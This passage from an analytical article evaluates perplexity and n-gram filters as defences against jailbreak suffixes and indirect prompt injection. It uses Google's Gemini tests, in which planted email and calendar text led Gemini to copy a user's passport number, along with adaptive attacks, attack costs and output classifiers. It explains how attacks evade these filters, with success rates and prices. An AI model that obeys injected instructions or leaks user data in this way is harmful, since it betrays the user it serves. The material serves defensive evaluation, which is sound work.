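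The samples were probably very small. The smallest sample that gives exactly 68.75% is 16 emails, with 11 detected, and 75% would be 12 out of 16. If those were the real numbers, the two models differed by one email, and Pro's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%.

The filter did better on attacks that the researchers optimised on Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, and then used against Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected 90% of them at a false positive rate of 0.562%. This test apparently used different harmless emails, because with 1,000 emails the rate would be a multiple of 0.1%. The smallest set that fits is 178 emails with one false alarm.

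With 20-token windows, the filter detected 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. These figures match 17 and 19 detections out of 21. They are so close to the result for the Gemma attacks that they probably come from the same emails. If so, comparing them with the 68.75% would not show that windows raised the detection rate by 20 points.

### Code, links and mathematics

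Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so the researchers warn that a single threshold and window size may not suit every topic.

Links are a particular problem in email because many newsletters put a random tracking code in each one, and no language model can predict random characters. If a code uses 64 different characters and each token covers two of them, each token has 4,096 equally likely values, so the perplexity is at least about 4,000. A code of 40 characters would fill an entire 20-token window. A threshold low enough to catch the fragments in the example above, at 5,000, could easily flag the newsletter too.

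Google's low false positive rates may mean that the spam emails contained few such links, or that the random tokens from Beam Search scored much higher than 5,000. Spam is also a poor substitute for a normal inbox, which can include a programmer's automated error reports or a physics student's formulas. The researchers did not report separate false positive rates for such emails.

An operator can deal with links by replacing each one with a short placeholder before measuring the email's perplexity. The model should also receive the placeholder instead of the link, or an attacker could hide fragments inside the link. The application can then put the real link back into the summary. Code and formulas can't be replaced this way, because the user may want help with them. A more lenient threshold for emails containing code wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker could add code to qualify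 for it.

Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for an assistant that reads many emails at once, and the researchers also call it high. If a user asks for a summary of 30 unread emails, there is about a 26% chance that the filter will wrongly flag at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Refusing the whole request would be annoying, but leaving out the flagged email without telling the user could be worse, since it might contain a deadline. The user can't fix this by rephrasing because someone else wrote the email.

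The application should therefore name the email it left out and let the user open it without the assistant. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar approach for Gemini's trained classifiers, which detect malicious instructions in emails and files. If only some of the material is malicious, Gemini can answer from the rest, and it shows the user a security notice.

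Repeated flags are also less useful for emails than for prompts, because the flagged account belongs to the intended victim and blocking it would be a mistake. An operator could block the sender instead, but Google's researchers assumed an attacker with several email addresses.

### The provider's cost advantage

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that a perplexity filter may need no extra computation if Google implements it properly, because Gemini has to process the email anyway to summarise it. In practice, the filter probably needs a little. To generate an answer, the software needs only the prediction that follows the last input token, so it can skip the final step of calculating probabilities for all the earlier ones. A filter needs that step for every token in the email, which is still much less work than running another model.

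The filter can also stop the attack after Gemini has processed the email, because reading malicious instructions does no harm as long as the application discards the output before sending anything or running a tool. With an ordinary perplexity filter, the provider can therefore check the email and process the request in the same run.

A company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's model usually can't see the probabilities of the input tokens, so it has to run a second model to calculate perplexity. NVIDIA's perplexity checks take an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU. At that speed, checking 30 emails one after another would take about 3.5 seconds, compared with about a minute on a CPU. The company can avoid making the user wait by checking emails as they arrive, but then it also pays for checks on emails that nobody ever asks the assistant to read.

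Google's false positive rates wouldn't carry over to the second model, so it also needs its own threshold.

### Attacks that take the filter into account

The results above are for attacks developed without the filter. For Gemini 2.0, the researchers also ran the attack searches with each defence switched on. In this test, the malicious text was in a calendar invitation, and the attack had to make Gemini copy the passport number into an event that the attacker could read. The table gives the success rate of the best attack text from each method.

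| Defence | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 75.0% | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 31.2% | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Warning to the model after the retrieved text | 8.4% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Check of the planned action against the user's request | 0% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Beam Search still worked 68% of the time, even though it uses the kind of random fragments the filter is meant to catch. In the 2023 test, by contrast, suffixes optimised for low perplexity lost most of their effect. One likely reason for the difference is that an injection depends less on the fragments, because its main part is a readable instruction that the model may already be inclined to follow.

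Google reports the best text from each search because an attacker can send the same one to many people. For the same reason, a filter that detects 75% of attack texts may offer little protection. If an attacker has ten texts and each has a 25% chance of passing, there is about a 94% chance that at least one passes. The attacker can look for one that does by sending them to their own account.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best attack optimised without the perplexity filter succeeded against it more than 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the best adaptive attack. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search a noisy signal, which makes attacks harder to improve but doesn't make the model safer. An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the 75% understates the risk.

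Across eight defences and three methods, adaptive attacks did at least as well as non-adaptive ones in 16 of 24 cases. The researchers conclude that any claim of robustness needs tests with both kinds. Results for Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on examples of injections, illustrate this need. Attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and only 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers ran TAP against Gemini 2.5 itself, it succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

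The best defence in the table uses a separate model that sees only the user's request and the action Gemini plans to take, not the email or invitation, and judges whether the two fit together. For example, sending an email doesn't fit a request for a summary. The defence is less useful if the user asked Gemini to forward some emails, because an attacker then only has to change the address. The researchers didn't measure how often it blocks legitimate actions, and it requires another model call, but for an operator worried about readable injections it is a better first defence to try than a perplexity filter.

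### Newer models and defences

Google shut down the Gemini 1.5 models on September 29, 2025, and the Gemini 2.0 Flash models on June 1, 2026, so the exact detection rates now have little practical value. The researchers found that results for a defence on Gemini 1.5 often didn't hold on Gemini 2.0, and recommended new tests for each version.

Gemini 2.5's training also reduced the need for a perplexity filter. Without any external defence, Beam Search's success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% in the email scenario and from 98.6% to 0% in the calendar scenario. TAP still succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. So most of the remaining attacks were readable, and a perplexity filter can't detect those. The filter may still be useful in front of a model without this training.

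*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), a later description of Google's defences, lists fixed rules, trained classifiers, checks by language models and further training of Gemini, but no perplexity filter. A classifier could use perplexity as one of its inputs, though Google doesn't mention this. When Google discovers a new attack, it generates variants and retrains the classifiers on them. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail with and without a defence to measure how much that defence helps.

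According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers now scan emails, files, web pages and search results before they reach the part of Gemini that plans its actions. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every injection, so it also restricts which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to, and has designed Gemini to ask the user for confirmation before high-impact actions.

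## An n-gram filter set to pass 99.9% of real text

The perplexity filters described so far all use a neural network to estimate how probable a text is. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) replaced the network with a table of n-gram counts. They mainly wanted to compare jailbreak methods fairly, which requires using the same rule for plausible text for every model under attack. The rule also works as a filter, and they tested it against stronger adaptive attacks than those in the 2023 test.

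### Counting pairs of tokens

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and the filter uses bigrams, which are sequences of two. If "peanut" occurs a million times in a large collection of text and "butter" follows it 400,000 times, the model gives "butter" a probability of about 40% after "peanut". If "parliament" never follows "peanut", its probability would be zero and the perplexity infinite, so the model adds one to the count of every possible pair. That gives "parliament" a probability of about one in a million.

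The counts come from a trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection that includes books, scientific papers, web pages, Reddit posts and code. The filter moves a window of eight tokens through the prompt, one token at a time, and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it. It flags the prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276. The threshold is this high because a model that uses only one previous token to predict the next gives even ordinary text a high perplexity.

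A single odd word doesn't trigger the filter. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100, and a pair that never occurs in the collection has a probability of 1 in a billion, which is realistic after a very common token. With two such pairs in a window, the perplexity is

((10^9)^2 × 100^5)^(1/7) = 10,000,

and the prompt passes. With three, it is 100,000, and the filter flags the prompt. A rare surname should therefore pass, but a run of unrelated fragments should not.

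Windows of eight tokens caught all 95 GCG suffixes that the researchers used to choose the settings, while windows of two or four tokens missed some. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse because many harmless sequences of three or more tokens never occur, even in a huge collection of text.

Looking up seven counts takes almost no time and needs no graphics processor. The tokeniser has 32,000 tokens, so there are at most about a billion pairs, and the table fits in the memory of an ordinary server. An operator can also see exactly which pairs caused a flag. With a neural filter, the operator would find it much harder to tell why a text scored high.

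### What the 99.9% refers to

Boreiko and colleagues chose the threshold so that 99.9% of ten million windows of real text pass. This is a rate per window, not per prompt. They also checked whole prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chat models, and about 99.9% passed, but those prompts averaged only 30 tokens.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is excellent for prompts that short. In the earlier example of a million prompts, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of 89,000.

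The false-alarm rate for a 1,000-token document, which has 993 windows, is uncertain. If each window had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the document would have a 63% chance of at least one. The true figure should be lower, because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens and tend to fail together. A 30-token prompt has 23 windows, so the document is like 43 of these prompts. If each prompt has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the document's chance is about 4%. By the same calculation, a 10,000-token contract would have a 35% chance. An operator who accepts long documents should set the threshold on whole documents.

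The filter is also unreliable outside English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, the filter rejected one of the English originals but 26% of the Spanish versions, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. They conclude that it generalises well on average, which is hard to accept given these rejection rates.

The filter rejected none of the Chinese or Korean versions, but some may have passed only because its table contains so little text in those languages. If a token never occurs in the collection, adding one to every count gives each possible next token a probability of 1 in 32,000. A window of such tokens has a perplexity of 32,000, just below the threshold, so it passes. If this is why the Chinese and Korean text passed, the filter couldn't detect nonsense in those languages either.

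### Ordinary and adapted attacks

The main experiment tested five attack methods on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. One was GCG, and another was PRS, which combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random changes. The other three methods produce more readable text. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request, AutoDan uses one to revise an existing jailbreak, and BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability.

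The table gives average success rates on the 300 requests. For the last column, the researchers changed each method so that it produced only prompts the filter would pass.

| Attack | No filter | Ordinary attack with filter | Adapted attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 0.9% | 24% |
| AutoDan | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

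(The paper prints an average of 9% for ordinary GCG with the filter, but the ten results behind it average 0.9%.)

The filter stopped almost every unreadable suffix from an attacker who ignored it. It did little against an attacker who knew the n-gram counts and the threshold, and the adapted versions of PRS and GCG still beat all three methods that produce readable text. But in the 2023 test, suffixes that took the filter into account worked about as well as no suffix. Boreiko and colleagues say that result created a false sense of security. PRS is a much better attack, although its template probably accounts for part of its success.

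The adapted suffixes aren't readable. For Llama2-7b, their median perplexity under the bigram model was 36,045, just under that filter's threshold. Under Llama2-7b itself it was 56,338, far above the 5,000 threshold of a neural filter that passes 99.9% of real text. The two measurements may not be exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a neural filter would probably catch most suffixes adapted to the bigram filter. Running both filters makes the attacker's search harder.

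### The price of getting past the filter

Boreiko and colleagues compared the amount of computation needed on Llama2-7b, using PRS and 50 requests. The prices below assume a GPU that performs 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Filter | Success | Median operations per attack | Approximate price | Price per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10^16 | $0.19 | $0.21 |
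| Bigram filter | 62% | 5.2 × 10^16 | $0.29 | $0.46 |
| Neural filter with windows | 62% | 2.3 × 10^17 | $1.30 | $2.10 |

The bigram filter roughly doubles the compute needed for a successful attack, and the neural filter raises it tenfold. The neural filter adds more because the attacker's search has to run a large model on every candidate to find out whether it would pass. The bigram filter only requires looking up counts, which takes as little compute for the attacker as for the operator.

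Boreiko and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the bigram filter. The attack had the same success rate against both filters, so in their view the neural filter only looks stronger because attacking it takes more computing time. That makes sense for researchers, who want to measure how robust a model is. An operator, by contrast, benefits when an attack is too expensive to run, but $2 won't deter anyone who badly wants a particular answer. It matters more to someone who wants thousands of answers, and only if each needs a new search. Attackers can also share finished suffixes, which others can use without paying for a search.

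Llama2-7b was also the model that the filter protected most. In the main experiment, adapting PRS to the filter lowered its success rate by 19 percentage points on Llama2-7b, but by only one point on Llama3.1-8b and not at all on Starling-7b. The bigram filter may therefore raise the price per success by much less on other models.

With a stricter threshold that passes only 95% of windows, PRS had trouble exceeding 25% on Llama2-7b. But if that threshold flags about 5% of short prompts, as the paper's comparison suggests, the filter would have about a 90% chance of wrongly flagging a 1,000-token document.

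The researchers then tried the suffixes from this test on larger models, including GPT-4o. The success rate stayed high on most of them, whatever the threshold. This seems to be evidence against relying on perplexity filters, since suffixes that had passed a strict filter still worked. The researchers, however, take it as a sign that providers could improve safety significantly by filtering on perplexity.

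### Readable suffixes

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, report a median perplexity of 23 for suffixes that read like ordinary sentences, based on only five examples, and 29,885 for GCG's, based on three. Some of their method's other suffixes scored in the hundreds or thousands. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 for the perplexity of the whole prompt cut GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but the readable suffixes' rate only fell from 76.9% to 76.0%. These rates are averages over 13 open models, and an attack counted as successful if any of eight suffixes worked.

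The filter in this test was lenient. It reduced the success rate of random-character suffixes only from 54.4% to 52.7%, and a filter that checked short windows would probably have caught many of them. But no sensible threshold would catch a suffix with a perplexity of 23, because ordinary prose often scores that high.

Other tests, including the audit *Breaking the Assumptions*, had similar results. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) also tested fluent jailbreaks against a perplexity filter and found no reduction in their success. In the experiment by Boreiko and colleagues, however, the filter blocked about a quarter of AutoDan's successful jailbreaks, but AutoDan's output isn't always fluent.

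Perplexity filters are therefore nearly useless against fluent suffixes. They can still reduce the number of successful attacks if fluent attacks are weaker than the ones the filter blocks, as they were for Boreiko and colleagues, whose three readable methods succeeded 10% to 22% of the time without a filter, compared with 89% for PRS. Li and Liu's results weaken this argument considerably, because their readable suffixes did better than GCG's and were much faster to find. A set of eight took about two minutes on one A100 processor, while the original GCG method needs about five hours for a single suffix.

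### Checking the answer

A classifier that checks the model's answer doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the prompt. Li and Liu tested one, Llama Guard 3, on the same attacks. It cut the success rate of the readable suffixes from 76.9% to 17.5%, and that of GCG from 64.7% to 8.5%. The perplexity filter had cut the readable suffixes' success rate by less than one percentage point.

Using both checks brought GCG down to 1.0% or less but left the readable suffixes at about 17%. The perplexity filter therefore still helps against unreadable suffixes, and it takes little enough compute to run first.

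The classifier helped less than average on Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the test. The readable suffixes succeeded 37.9% of the time without the classifier and 30.4% with it, possibly because this model's answers were mild enough to pass the classifier but still counted as successful attacks.

*Diagnose Before You Refine* compared checks on prompts and on answers, using Qwen2.5-7B. When Llama Guard checked the prompts, the strongest attack still succeeded 47% of the time. A different classifier, which checked the answers, reduced every attack's success rate to between 1% and 4%. Part of the difference may come from the classifiers, but harmful intent is plausibly easier to disguise in a question than in a useful answer to it.

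An output classifier costs more than a filter on the prompt because the model has to write an answer before the classifier can block it, so the operator also pays for the blocked answers. An application that streams text must either hold it back until the classifier has checked it or risk showing part of a harmful answer.

Classifiers also make mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and checked several classifiers against those labels. The original Llama Guard missed 52% of the harmful answers. Its successor missed 13% but wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. All 2,000 were answers to harmful requests, so the false positive rate for normal traffic is probably lower.

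Skilled attackers can get past classifiers too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers evades them almost every time.

Unreadable suffixes can also fool a classifier directly. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that design new search methods for suffixes. Their best method got GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI for filtering prompts and answers, to label 80% of 40 harmful requests as safe, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. A gibberish filter in front of such a classifier might catch many of these suffixes, though the attacker could adapt to it. The attack should be harder against a classifier that reads only the answer, because the attacker would have to make the model repeat the suffix.

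### Unreadable suffixes in 2026

The value of a gibberish filter depends on whether attackers can still use unreadable suffixes against current models. They clearly can against open models. *Claudini* also reports 100% success against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but the attack only had to make the model write one chosen word, as in the test with the word "purple". Both results required access to the model's weights.

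Attackers targeting commercial models have to reuse suffixes optimised on open ones. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this using suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat with several versions of GCG. Between 42% and 57% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from 2025. The range was 43% to 84% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 5% to 27% on Gemma-7B, an old open model. The main results don't include requests without a suffix, so they don't show how much the suffixes contributed.

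None of these is a leading model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says briefly, without figures, that the latest models have better defences against GCG suffixes. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan found that GCG succeeds less often on larger models, though the three models tested came from different developers and the largest had about 20 billion parameters. Li and Liu tried their readable suffixes on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 5.4% of the attacks worked. A simple opening phrase worked 4.0% of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

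No published test seems to show an unreadable suffix working reliably on a leading 2026 model. That is weak evidence that none would, because few researchers have tried and companies don't publish every attack they find.

People who attack leading models can also keep trying over a conversation, which is easier and can be done entirely in normal sentences. Cisco, which sells security products, compared single prompts with repeated attempts in a conversation. Against Claude models, 2% to 4% of the single prompts and 11% to 16% of the conversations succeeded. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

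A gibberish filter is therefore most useful to an operator who runs an open model, since attackers can download the same weights and optimise suffixes on them directly. An operator who buys access to a leading commercial model probably gains much less. The bigram filter takes so little compute that it may still be worth having, if it rarely flags prompts the service has received in the past.
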